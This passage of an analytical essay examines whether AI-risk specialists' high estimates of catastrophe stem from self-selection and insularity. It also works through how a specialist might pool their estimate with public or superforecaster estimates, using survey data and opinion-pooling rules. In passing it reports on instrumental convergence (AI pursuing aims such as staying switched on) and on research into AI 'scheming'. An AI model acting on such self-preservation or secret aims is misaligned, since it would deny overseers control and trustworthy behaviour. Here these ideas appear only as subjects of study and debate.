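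The model assumes that everyone has the same information, that worry alone decides who joins, and that nobody's estimate changes afterwards. All of these assumptions are false to some degree. People also join because they like the problems, need a job or have a friend in the field, which weakens the selection for worry. Specialists do change their estimates as they learn. If they had joined at random and then found evidence 14 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, their estimate would have risen from 2% to the same 22%. A survey taken only after people have joined can't distinguish this from pure selection.

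In the model, the missing opinions are those of people who studied the same evidence and stayed out of the field. Their average estimate in the strict version is about 1.5%. A specialist who wants to correct for selection should try to find out what those people think, and combine their estimates with the specialists' own to recover the original average of 2%. The general public were never part of the original group, because they haven't studied the evidence, so selection gives a specialist no reason to move towards the public's ranking. If equally informed people outside the field averaged 15%, the right correction would be small, however little the public worried.

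Selection also doesn't change any specialist's own estimate. But it would be a mistake for a specialist at 22% to feel more confident because most colleagues are close to 22%. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, by C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher who studies how groups form beliefs, describes a believer in the Paleo diet who gathers a circle of trusted advisers because they believe in it too. Their agreement should count for far less than usual, even if each of them reached the belief independently, because the way the believer picked them guaranteed that they would agree.

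Specialists disagree openly with one another, as the February 2026 poll of leaders in existential-risk work showed, and people who defend the field often point this out. But strong selection is compatible with a lot of disagreement if it works gradually. Suppose a person's chance of joining is proportional to their estimated odds, so that someone at 10% is 11 times as likely to join as someone at 1%. The specialists' average then rises to about 16%, while their estimates stay just as spread out as everyone else's, with the middle half running from about 7% to 35%. A newcomer to this field would hear people at 7% argue with people at 35%, but might never meet anyone at 2%.

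### Losing sceptics at every step

Selection also affects who hears the arguments. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes a model by the economist Philip Trammell in which people hear the case for an unusual claim in rounds. Those who find a round convincing enough stay for the next, and the rest leave. How convincing an argument seems depends on its real strength and some random error.

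Suppose the case has five steps, and at each one 30% of the people still listening reject the step and stop listening. Of 1,000 people who start, about 168 reach the end and believe the conclusion, while the other 832 reject the case along the way. Those who remain can truthfully report that everyone who has heard the whole case accepts it. Every sceptic will also look like an outlier to them, having rejected a step that 70% of the people who considered it found convincing.

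Self-selection should make specialists careful about complaining that critics haven't engaged with the arguments. The complaint may be true of nearly every critic and still be poor evidence that the arguments are sound. A study that keeps sceptics listening to the end avoids much of this problem, so the Forecasting Research Institute's project with 11 sceptics is more valuable than its size suggests.

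Self-selection also affects which arguments get written. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% may well spend ten years writing papers about why, but someone who thinks it is one in a million is unlikely to. The published arguments will then look lopsided whoever is right, much as a library of works by professional theologians contains more detailed defences of God's existence than attacks on it. But this effect should weaken as a debate gets older. People have argued about AI catastrophe for more than twenty years, which makes it harder to believe that there is a decisive objection nobody has taken the time to write down.

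Noosphere89 also quotes the writer 1a3orn, who says that a movement with an implausible early step or an abrasive leader may face fewer objections to its later steps, because the people best able to raise those objections have already left in irritation. This can happen without anyone planning it.

In the discussion below the post, a commenter, Raemon, gives a different account of becoming worried. Raemon had distrusted the case for AI risk because it was complicated, and a clever argument can persuade people of something false. Reading the critics helped change Raemon's mind over four years, because they didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 accepts that poor replies are some evidence for the arguments, but thinks the filter limits how much anyone can learn from them.

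That seems right. If most critics spend an afternoon on their reply and defenders spend years, the replies will tend to look poor whether or not the risk is real. Raemon says some more recent critics have addressed most of the real points but haven't made a small risk seem plausible. An exchange with those critics should count for much more than any number of quick dismissals.

### Other fields full of believers

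The philosophy of religion is the usual example of a field whose specialists disagree with their neighbours. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed their profession in 2009. They asked the same questions again in 2020, as Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, explain, so that people could compare the results. In 2009, about 73% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism and 15% towards theism. But Skeptic Ink (2013) reports that only 21% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were atheists, compared with 87% of other philosophers. (The 87% is higher than the overall 73% presumably because the comparison leaves out people who took neither side.)

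That leaves about 79% of the specialists and 13% of the others as theists. For selection alone to produce this gap, a theist would have to be roughly 25 times as likely as an atheist to choose the subject. This is plausible, since a philosopher who thinks that God exists will probably find few questions more important, while an atheist may see little reason to study the subject. The rival explanation is that people who study the arguments for God's existence discover that they are good. Skeptic Ink, an atheist blog network, strongly suspects that selection explains the gap.

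People can also disagree about who the relevant experts are. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* reports that 67% of all philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism in 2020, and argues that this is a poor reason to think the case for God is weak. A Christian who cites the specialists and an atheist who cites the whole profession can each accuse the other of choosing the wrong experts.

Researchers can separate selection from learning by asking specialists what they believed before they entered the field. A later article on Skeptic Ink describes the results for philosophers of religion. Most were already theists when they started, and more of them then moved towards atheism or agnosticism than towards theism. So selection explains most of the gap, and study seems to have narrowed it a little.

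The second result is easy to misread, because a mostly theist group has more theists who could change their minds. In a department with 80 theists and 20 atheists, if a tenth of each side switched for no good reason, eight people would give up theism and only two would adopt it. To learn anything about the arguments, we would need to compare the rates at which theists and atheists switch.

Climate scientists are probably self-selected too, since people who care about the environment have more reason to study the climate. Hardly anyone thinks this makes their agreement about global warming worthless. One reason is that outsiders can check the measurements. The American physicist Richard Muller doubted the temperature records, reanalysed them with his own team, and announced in 2012 that the warming was real and nearly all caused by people. Another reason, which Nguyen mentions, is that scientists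 in other fields have good grounds for choosing whom to trust about the climate, so their agreement is further evidence even if most have never analysed the data.

Parapsychologists, who study claims such as telepathy and foreseeing the future, are at the other extreme. Few people would spend a career on telepathy if they were sure it didn't exist. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported a series of experiments in which students seemed to sense events before they happened. Other psychologists repeated some of the experiments and did not find the effect. The number of parapsychologists who believe in such abilities is therefore very weak evidence for them, because independent tests were possible and did not support the belief.

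Climate science, the philosophy of religion and AI risk research probably all attract believers, so self-selection can't be used to tell which of them to trust. It matters more whether people who don't share a belief can test it, and what they find when they do. By this standard, claims about what AI systems will be able to do resemble climate science, because anyone can run a benchmark, and specialists have predicted AI progress better than most outsiders. Claims about whether people would lose control of much more capable systems are closer to the philosophy of religion for now. Experiments on present systems provide some evidence, but people disagree about how much they reveal about later systems.

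### Whether the cause of a belief counts against it

A specialist might think that if they had gone to a different university, or never met a particular friend, they would now believe the risk was 1%. Philosophers disagree about whether a thought like this should lower anyone's confidence.

*Lucky to be rational* (Elga, 2008) describes a student who tosses a coin to choose between Oxford and Harvard and goes to Oxford. The student comes to accept a philosophical doctrine popular there, then learns that studying at Harvard would have led them to the opposite opinion from the same evidence. Elga thinks the right response depends on how the university influenced the student. If both universities teach the same standards of reasoning but students violate them by trusting the local professors too much, the student should become less confident. If the universities teach different standards and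 students at each apply them perfectly, the discovery gives the student no special reason to doubt the doctrine.

Elga compares the first kind of student to a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that the plane is high enough for the thin air to impair judgement. Pilots short of oxygen often feel relaxed and confident, so the pilot should doubt the calculation even if it seems flawless and is correct.

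Insularity could affect a specialist in the same way. A specialist might arrive in Berkeley with an estimate of 5% and have one of 30% two years later, mostly because everyone at lunch talks as if disaster were likely. If lunch companions should have less influence than this by the specialist's own standards, the specialist should lower the estimate. Someone whose estimate rose because of new experiments has no such reason to lower it.

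Other differences between specialists and sceptics, such as how far they trust long theoretical arguments, look more like differences in standards. On Elga's view, specialists may keep their standards even after learning that another career would have given them different ones. But sceptics may keep theirs too, so this defence doesn't help an undecided reader choose between the two groups' estimates.

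Many people find Elga's permissive answer hard to accept. Schechter's reply sets out the natural objection that a belief that depends partly on an irrelevant factor doesn't reflect the evidence alone, so you ought to hold it less strongly. Vavova's approach to disagreement, which she has also applied to irrelevant influences, suggests a middle position, that you should lower your confidence to the extent that learning about the influence gives you good independent reason to think you are mistaken. You get hardly any such reason from learning that you first heard about AI risk from a flatmate, but quite a lot from learning that nine tenths of the equally capable people who read the same case were unconvinced.

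Self-selection also differs from Elga's coin toss. The coin sent the student to Oxford, and Oxford then shaped the belief. In pure self-selection, the belief came first and led the person to the job, so the job can't have distorted that initial judgement. Worries about the causes of belief therefore apply mainly to what happens to specialists after they join, while the problem with self-selection is how the rest of us interpret their agreement.

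### What AI experts know about safety research

There is a little direct evidence on whether learning about AI safety makes people more worried. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Two thirds were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated how well they knew various technical terms, then gave their opinions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

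| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

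Many of the experts didn't know the specialists' basic ideas. Only 21% said they knew a fair amount or more about instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The less the experts knew about the idea, the more likely they were to call catastrophic risks overstated. Those familiar with scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, were also less likely to agree that we can always turn AI off (15%, compared with 41% of the rest).

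Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Another possible explanation is that people who already worry about AI read about it and learn the vocabulary. Churchgoers who can define transubstantiation are more likely to believe in it than people who can't, mainly because believers have more reason to learn the word. Only 8% of respondents knew one of the survey's terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", well or fairly well. It is Yudkowsky's name for the idea that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Knowing the term is probably better evidence of time spent on the community's websites than of understanding modern AI.

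The relationship is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The few safety researchers in the sample could have produced all of it. They made up about 9% of the sample, and on this statement their average was about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's. If they were also two standard deviations more familiar with the idea, a reasonable guess, they would produce a correlation of

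−(0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × 1.4) = −0.23

even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study, so they had shared an environment as well as a career.

Field's survey also included an experiment, which can better separate learning from selection. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor highly advanced AI. Participants were slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the article.

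This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptical experts just haven't heard the argument. The readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past them, about 22 for each text, so a small effect wouldn't have shown up. At Harvard, an hour of argument moved newcomers by 12 points, but they had chosen to come.

About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and people who already cared about AI safety may have been more willing to answer. The most concerned participants knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so both groups have gaps in their knowledge.

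### Missing voices and distrusted voices

Nguyen distinguishes two forms of insularity. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust outside voices. Meeting a good critic can burst a bubble, because its members have no particular reason to dismiss the critic. In an echo chamber, exposure to critics may increase that distrust. If a leader has told followers that outsiders will call them lunatics, each outsider who does so makes the leader look more reliable.

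There is a good deal of evidence that AI safety has some features of a bubble. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often live with, date and work with one another. Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has alone given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. Researchers often publish on their own websites and forums because academic journals and conferences are slow. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

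These habits have practical advantages, and some are common among academics, who also marry one another and depend on a few funders. But a small group that shares friends, money and reading can mistake one opinion for many. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who make a similar complaint about experiments on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. They say that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of these papers, and that many of them already expect dangerous AI soon. The critics compare these authors with the scientists who tried to teach apes language fifty years ago and read too much into the apes' behaviour. These researchers still think scheming deserves serious study.

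A talk announcement from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes work by Ahmed and colleagues on how the AI safety community sustains itself and on its "epistemic culture", meaning its shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine career advice, web forums, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and connect these with the community's growing influence on companies and governments. If a career adviser persuades a student that AI is the most important problem and the student becomes a specialist, the student's opinion may later appear in a survey as evidence for that view. The adviser may be sincere and correct, but the survey answer still partly reflects successful recruitment.

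Training programmes can add to self-selection and insularity. A residential course separates young people from their usual friends and surrounds them with impressive people who share a belief, which tends to increase agreement with it whether or not it is true. Applicants are already interested, organisers pick those who seem promising, and participants who remain unconvinced are less likely to return as teachers. Organisers could measure some of these effects by recording applicants' risk estimates before the course and following up with everyone afterwards, including rejected applicants.

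In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argued that the existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose. In the 2024 book version, they say a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach defines existential risk by the loss of a vast amount of future value, and they think it doesn't represent most people's values.

This is mainly a criticism of values, and unusual values don't make someone a bad judge of whether AI will kill everyone. But they can affect estimates of existential catastrophe, because that term also covers the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Someone who expects humanity to fill the galaxy may count a comfortable future confined to Earth as a catastrophe, unlike someone who never expected more than that. A high estimate could therefore come partly from a broad definition of catastrophe.

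The pair also say that, before they published, some senior people in the field warned them privately that criticising its central figures could cost them funding, and that some tried to stop the paper. They didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. After the paper came out, a prominent member of effective altruism publicly offered to help fund more criticism of this kind. Even an unjustified fear can keep critics quiet, so insiders may have more objections than they publish.

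It's harder to show that AI safety is an echo chamber. Some habits suggest it is, such as paying attention only to people who have proved that they can reason about strange futures. A capable economist who thought about AI risk for a month and decided it wasn't worth more time would never qualify. The AI Alignment Forum, where many specialists publish, requires authors to earn the trust of existing members. Newcomers also learn to expect certain objections, such as "just turn it off", and may take hearing them as confirmation of their views.

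But under Nguyen's full definition, people must accept a set of core beliefs to belong to an echo chamber, and those beliefs include reasons to distrust everyone outside. AI safety doesn't fit this well. Open Philanthropy funded the Forecasting Research Institute's project with sceptics and is the main funder of Transformer, which published the complaint about insularity. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, although several of its staff came from leading AI companies, according to Transformer. Specialists also read the same newspapers and attend the same universities as everyone else, and for years most people there thought their ideas absurd.

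Distrust of outsiders is sometimes justified. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most people around them. To judge whether specialists distrust their critics too much, we need to know how good the critics are, which we can't learn from a description of the specialists' social life.

### Pressures towards optimism

The groups with lower estimates are also self-selected, because someone who expects building AI to end in disaster has a strong reason to do something else. In the model, if only the least worried half became AI developers, the developers' estimates would centre on about 0.6% instead of 2%. If everyone except the most worried tenth became developers, their estimates would centre on 1.5%. The distortion therefore grows with the number of people who stay out of AI development because of fear. Self-selection may make the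 5% median among AI researchers somewhat too low.

Pressure inside the companies can have the same effect. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its drawbacks. Another former employee, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, described policy, communications and legal staff searching drafts for anything unflattering. Researchers sometimes didn't start projects they expected to have trouble getting approved. Outsiders who read only the published work would then see fewer worrying results than the company's staff had reason to look for.

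Some commercial incentives favor reassuring people about AI, but others favor warning them. Transformer also accuses AI companies of "safety-washing", by which it means warning that the technology could be catastrophic and then presenting themselves as the responsible people who must build it first. Charities that work on AI risk also have a reason not to conclude that the risk is tiny.

Some specialists have risked money or given up jobs over their concerns about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Such choices are good evidence that people mean what they say, and make it less plausible that specialists in general are exaggerating for money. They're weak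 evidence that the estimates are accurate, because people have also made great sacrifices for false beliefs.

Specialists who changed their minds are more informative, because they were not worried from the start. Hinton had worked on AI for decades before he left Google in 2023 and said that he now thought AI might surpass people much sooner than he had believed. Raemon took four years to be persuaded. But the number of converts can mislead, as it does among philosophers of religion. If 900 of 1,000 AI researchers were unworried and 100 were worried, and 5% of each side changed their minds at random, 45 would become worried and only five would stop worrying, even though nobody had found a better argument.

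A more useful measure would be the share of unworried people who become worried after studying the case for AI risk, and the share of worried people who stop worrying. A survey could ask specialists what estimate they would have given before entering the field, though their recall would be imperfect. It would also have to find people who studied the case and then left, since a survey of current specialists would miss most of those who stopped believing in the danger.

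## How far a specialist's estimate should move

A specialist who accepts that colleagues are self-selected and that most of the public has never studied the question may still not know how much to change an estimate of 10%. One method is to treat the public's low ranking of AI as evidence, and compare how likely that ranking would be if a catastrophe were coming and if it were not. Another is to average the specialist's probability with the public's. Both calculations are simple, but the results depend heavily on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

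### The ranking as an observation

Suppose the public would rank AI low with a probability of 70% in a world heading for an existential catastrophe and 80% in a world that isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, so the specialist's new odds are

1/9 × 0.875 = 0.097,

and the estimate falls from 10% to about 8.9%.

Even this small fall is justified only if something explains the ten-point difference between the two probabilities. People's reactions to today's chatbots can't explain it, because both probabilities must take the specialist's own evidence as given. People's experience of how employers and regulators handle new machines might, if that experience would differ between the two worlds and people draw on it when a pollster asks about extinction. A specialist who doubts either condition should use a ratio closer to 1.

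Halving the estimate to 5% takes a ratio of about 0.47. If the chance of a low ranking is 80% in the safe world, it would have to be only 38% in the dangerous one. A public heading for catastrophe would then usually rank AI high, for some reason the specialist hadn't taken into account, and it's hard to think what that reason could be. More surveys don't help much, because it would take five or six independent results with a ratio of 0.875 to halve the estimate, and polls of the same public are far from independent.

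A result that the specialist fully expected should move nothing. Under the figures above, the specialist should have given a low ranking a probability of

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 79%.

If the public had ranked AI high instead, the ratio would have been 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, and the estimate would have risen to 14.3%. Weighted by the 79% chance of a low ranking and the 21% chance of a high one, the two possible estimates, 8.9% and 14.3%, average to the original 10%. So nobody can know before a survey that it will lower their estimate. Someone who would lower their estimate slightly after a low ranking has to be willing to raise it considerably more after a high one.

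Most specialists have known for years that the public ranks AI below nuclear war. If a specialist was certain of the result before opening the survey, it had a probability of 100% in both worlds, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 10%. That 10% should already account for whatever evidence the ranking provides. A specialist who knew about the ranking but had never thought about what it implied should adjust the estimate once, and not again if next year's poll has the same result.

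Another reason to expect small changes is that the public can't perceive the outcome itself, and can at most pick up signs of how risky the situation is. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) illustrates why this matters with an urn that holds some fair coins and some that land heads two times out of three. Two people draw a coin, and each has separate evidence about which kind it is that leads them to give heads a probability of 60%. If they treat each other's 60% as direct evidence about the toss, they will go up to 69%, which is higher than any coin in the urn allows. They should instead update their views on which kind of coin they drew, which raises heads only to 63%.

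A specialist's 10% could have a similar structure. Suppose the specialist thinks the risk is equally likely to be 19% or 1%. If the public is slightly less likely to rank AI low when the risk is 19%, with the same ratio of 0.875, the probability that the risk is 19% falls from 50% to 46.7%, and the overall estimate falls to 9.4% rather than 8.9%. Halving the estimate would now take a ratio of 0.29. Even a very large survey could not lower the estimate below 1%, because that is the lower of the two possible risks.

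### Averaging the probabilities

Easwaran and colleagues accept that likelihood ratios are the correct standard, but point out that people rarely have the numbers to calculate them. You would need to know in advance how probable every possible answer was in every possible situation. If two other people each give answers about two claims in steps of 10%, there are more than 300,000 combinations. Pooling is a shortcut that combines several people's probabilities by a stated rule.

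Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. If the specialist's estimate is s, the public's is l, and the public gets a weight of w, the result is

(1 − w) × s + w × l.

Geometric pooling takes the same weighted average of the log odds and then converts the result back to a probability. Starting from 10%, the two rules give these results:

| Public's estimate | Linear, 10% weight | Geometric, 10% weight | Linear, 20% weight | Geometric, 20% weight |
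|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10.5% | 10.4% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 6.4% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.0% | 2.7% | 8.0% | 0.7% |

The three estimates in the first column resemble answers people have given. In Rethink Priorities' American survey, the median was 15% and the most common answer was 1%. One in ten million is close to the "1 in X" answers that the Forecasting Research Institute collected.

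The pooling rule and the choice of public estimate can matter much more than the weight given to that estimate, although people who argue about deference usually argue about the weight. With linear pooling, doubling the weight never changes the result by more than about one percentage point. In the bottom row, switching from the linear to the geometric rule at the same 10% weight lowers the estimate from 9% to 2.7%. The weight becomes important only when a specialist combines the geometric rule with a very small public estimate.

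The two rules differ because they measure distance differently. As probabilities, 1% and one in ten million are less than one percentage point apart, so at a weight of 10%, replacing one with the other changes the result by less than a tenth of a point. In log odds, 1% is 2.4 below the specialist's 10%, and one in ten million is 13.9 below it.

A geometric pool is easier to judge as a likelihood ratio, which is the public's odds divided by the specialist's, raised to the power of the public's weight. With a weight of 10%, a public estimate of 2% gives a ratio of 0.84, and an estimate of one in ten million gives 0.25. A ratio of 0.47 would halve the specialist's estimate, so 0.25 is much stronger evidence. But changing the question's format moved the Forecasting Research Institute's median from 2% to less than one in ten million. A specialist who used the geometric rule would therefore revise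 their estimate of AI risk sharply because of a survey question's format.

Linear pooling isn't safer in general, because it limits the damage from answers that are far too low but not from answers that are far too high. If the public estimate were 90%, linear pooling with a weight of 10% would raise the specialist's estimate to 18%, compared with 14.7% for geometric pooling. Linear pooling also treats one in a thousand and one in ten million almost identically, even when there was an excellent reason for giving the smaller number.

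A specialist who can't decide between the rules could report a range. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) includes pooling with imprecise probabilities among the methods it surveys. For the bottom row at a weight of 10%, a range from 2.7% to 9% would at least show how much the answer depends on the choice of rule.

### What the rules assume

Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that linear pooling represents a group fairly but is a poor way to find the truth. A committee that must publish one figure can use it to give every member a say. The pooled result for any event depends only on what the members think about that event, so a chair can't change the result by adding another item to the agenda. But a specialist who wants to know whether AI will cause a catastrophe doesn't need a compromise that represents everyone.

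Linear pooling gives different answers depending on whether people pool their estimates before or after accounting for new information, which suggests a problem with the method. Suppose a specialist at 10% and a member of the public at 1% pool their estimates with equal weights, and both learn of an experiment that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by four. If they pool first and then update on the experiment, they reach 18.9%. If they update first and then pool, they reach 17.3%. Geometric pooling gives 11.8% in either order.

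Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when people have the same information and disagree only about how to interpret it. This fits specialists who have read the same papers but give different estimates. If they all say 10%, the group's estimate should also be 10%.

When people have separate information, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying instead of averaging. Suppose two specialists both started at 2%. One ran experiments on AI systems, the other studied how governments respond to warnings, and each now says 10%. If their evidence is independent, each specialist's evidence multiplies the odds by 5.4, and together they should be at about 38%. Both kinds of average would leave them at 10%. In *Updating on the evidence of others*, Pettigrew and Weisberg explain that for opinions about objective chances, this kind of multiplication in effect adds the other person's evidence to your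 own.

The public and the specialists share some information, and each group has some that the other lacks, so neither description fits them well. Dietrich and List acknowledge that such mixed cases need more complicated rules and that no single rule works everywhere.

Multiplying also requires a neutral point, the answer that counts as no evidence either way. In the simplest version of the rule that Easwaran and colleagues propose, the neutral point is 50%, so any lower answer counts as evidence against the claim. A specialist at 10% who applied this version to a member of the public at 15% would fall to 1.9%, even though the other person was more worried. This result is clearly wrong, and Easwaran and colleagues let the neutral point vary, as in their example of a basketball fan who is always too hopeful about the Los Angeles Clippers. If you expect this fan to give the Clippers a 60% chance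 of winning an evenly balanced game, then hearing 60% is no reason to change your mind.

Nobody knows what the neutral point is for public estimates of extinction. Suppose people who knew nothing about AI would typically say 30%, because they overestimate rare and dramatic dangers. An answer of 15% would then be mildly reassuring. With an exponent of 0.1, which acts as a small weight, it would lower a specialist's estimate from 10% to 9.2%. If people who knew nothing about AI would say 5%, the same answer would be a mild warning and raise the specialist's estimate to 11.1%. So we can't tell from the 15% alone whether the specialist's estimate should go up or down.

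Repeated averaging also makes the result depend on the order of the estimates. Easwaran and colleagues consider three people with estimates of 30%, 50% and 80%. If the person at 30% averages with the person at 50% and then with the person at 80%, the result is 60%. In the opposite order, it is 52.5%. Repeated averaging can also give polls more weight than a specialist intended. Suppose a specialist starts at 10% and reads ten polls that each put the public at 1%. If each new poll gets a weight of 10%, the specialist ends up at 4.1%, and the original estimate has only about a third of the total weight.

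The combined estimate can also depend on whether people pool their conclusions or the steps that lead to them. Suppose a specialist sees an 80% chance that AI far more capable than people will arrive, and a 12.5% chance that it will cause a catastrophe if it does. A member of the public says 20% and 5%. Their overall estimates are 10% and 1%, which average to 5.5%. Averaging each step first gives 50% and 8.75%, which multiply to about 4.4%.

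Pooling the estimates for each step separately lets a specialist give the public more weight on the steps it may know more about. A specialist could ignore the public on whether such AI will arrive, but give 30% weight to people with long experience of institutions on whether society would keep it under control. The estimate for the second step would then fall from 12.5% to 10.25%, and the overall estimate to 8.2%. This would require a survey that asked about each step separately, rather than one that asked people to rank threats.

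### The case for little or no movement

The specialist should hardly change their estimate if they already have the public's evidence and could have predicted the ranking. A reader commenting on *Independent impressions*, a 2021 post by Michael Aird, points out that people may be unconcerned about a danger because of a persuasive argument you haven't heard, or because they haven't thought about it much and it isn't fashionable to worry about. Only the first reason should change your mind. Polls mostly seem to reflect the second, since people who have barely considered AI are unlikely to have found a decisive objection.

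The weak point is the assumption that the specialist has weighed the evidence properly. But the opinions of people who have never seen an argument are unlikely to reveal a flaw in it. A specialist can therefore ignore the polls and still lower their estimate for other reasons, such as a good criticism from a colleague.

Others would make a small discount, with a ratio of around 0.8 or 0.9. They can appeal to what Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, calls Modest Believing, the principle that your confidence should reflect the evidence that you are prone to error. He describes a teacher who learns that American men tend to mark papers differently when the name at the top sounds female or Black. The teacher can't detect this bias in himself, but he should still be less confident in his marks than if he had graded anonymously. Similarly, specialists can't tell by introspection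 whether they exaggerate a danger they have spent years thinking about, and wide disagreement might be one of the few warnings they get.

Evidence that a specialist may be wrong does not by itself show that the public is right. The teacher has learned that his marks may be wrong, but not that the students' own marks would be better. A specialist who comes to distrust their reasoning should move towards whatever they would have believed without it. One specialist might then put the risk at 2%, while another, who thinks any more intelligent species is dangerous by default, might put it at 20%. The small discount therefore also requires public dissent to be at least slightly more common when specialists have overestimated the risk than when they have not.

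A ratio this close to 1 is also very hard to estimate. Nobody has measured how public opinion would differ between a safe world and a dangerous one, so someone who uses 0.875 can't show that a colleague who uses 1 is mistaken. The difference between their answers, 8.9% and 10%, is smaller than the rounding in most specialists' estimates.

A specialist who isn't convinced that modesty is rational may still have reason to practise it. Christensen imagines a student, Modini, who believes modestly and then meets more experienced philosophers who think people should trust their own minds instead. Being modest, Modini defers to them and comes to doubt that modesty is rational, but keeps believing modestly because ignoring one's own fallibility tends to produce false beliefs. Christensen thinks it can be rational to believe in a way you suspect is irrational, although he doubts that an appeal to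 accuracy like Modini's can justify this in general.

### The case for a large move towards the public

The best argument for a large move is that years of study may have made specialists more confident without making them more accurate. Christensen describes Jocko, a philosopher with strong opinions on many disputed questions. In a survey of 100 such questions, a randomly chosen colleague would disagree with him on about half. If Jocko is right about most of them, he must be very lucky or exceptionally talented, and he has no good reason to think he is either. A specialist whose estimate is ten times that of most other people should likewise ask why their own is more likely to be right. Having read more is a poor reason if reading more doesn't improve anyone's forecasts.

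Someone who finds this convincing might give the public almost all the weight, but they would still need to decide what the public thinks. If a specialist starts at 10% and uses linear pooling with a 90% weight on the public, a public estimate of 1% would lower the specialist's estimate to 1.9%, and a public estimate of 15% would raise it to 14.5%. A large reduction therefore requires trusting the public's judgement that AI is less dangerous than nuclear war, and setting aside the median probability that people in the same country gave when a pollster asked for one. That trust is difficult to defend given how the public compares AI with asteroids.

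A large reduction also requires the public's errors to be fairly independent and to average out near the truth, which is unlikely if most people share one picture of AI. Jocko's case differs from the specialist's because his opponents share his training and have studied the same arguments, so he can't attribute their disagreement to a lack of information.

### The case for moving towards informed outsiders

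A specialist can give the public's view very little weight and still change their estimate a lot, by giving weight to people who have studied the arguments without joining the field. These people have much of the specialists' evidence, and they include the kind of people that surveys of specialists miss because of self-selection.

A specialist could reasonably start by giving the superforecasters' estimate equal weight, since the Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the early questions of its persuasion tournament. The superforecasters put extinction caused by AI at 0.38%. Giving that equal weight would lower a specialist's estimate from 10% to 5.2% with linear pooling, or to 2.0% with geometric pooling. Both drops are far larger than the one from 10% to 8.9%.

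But the superforecasters gave that estimate in 2022, before several years of AI progress that surprised them. If they would now say 2%, the specialist would end up at 6.0% with linear pooling or 4.5% with geometric pooling. These results are closer together than before because the outsiders' estimate is closer to the specialist's. A new survey of informed outsiders might therefore do more to settle the size of the update than further argument about the pooling rules.

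How far an estimate should move also depends on the outcome being estimated. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in the tournament gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 14.5% and geometric pooling gives 13.6%. In relative terms, the two groups disagree much less about catastrophe than about extinction, and the choice of pooling rule matters much less too. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers only extinction, so a specialist should average it only with other estimates of extinction.

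This position also depends on the choice of outsiders. The superforecasters would lower a specialist's estimate, but the audience at Soares's Harvard talk would raise it. The superforecasters deserve much more deference, because they have a record of accuracy and had not gone to hear one side of the case. But their record comes from short-term questions, so deferring to them assumes that the same skill works for an event without precedent. Specialists who doubt this can reasonably give the superforecasters less than equal weight, but they would also have to doubt their own long-term judgement, because they have no better record on such questions.

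### Keeping two estimates

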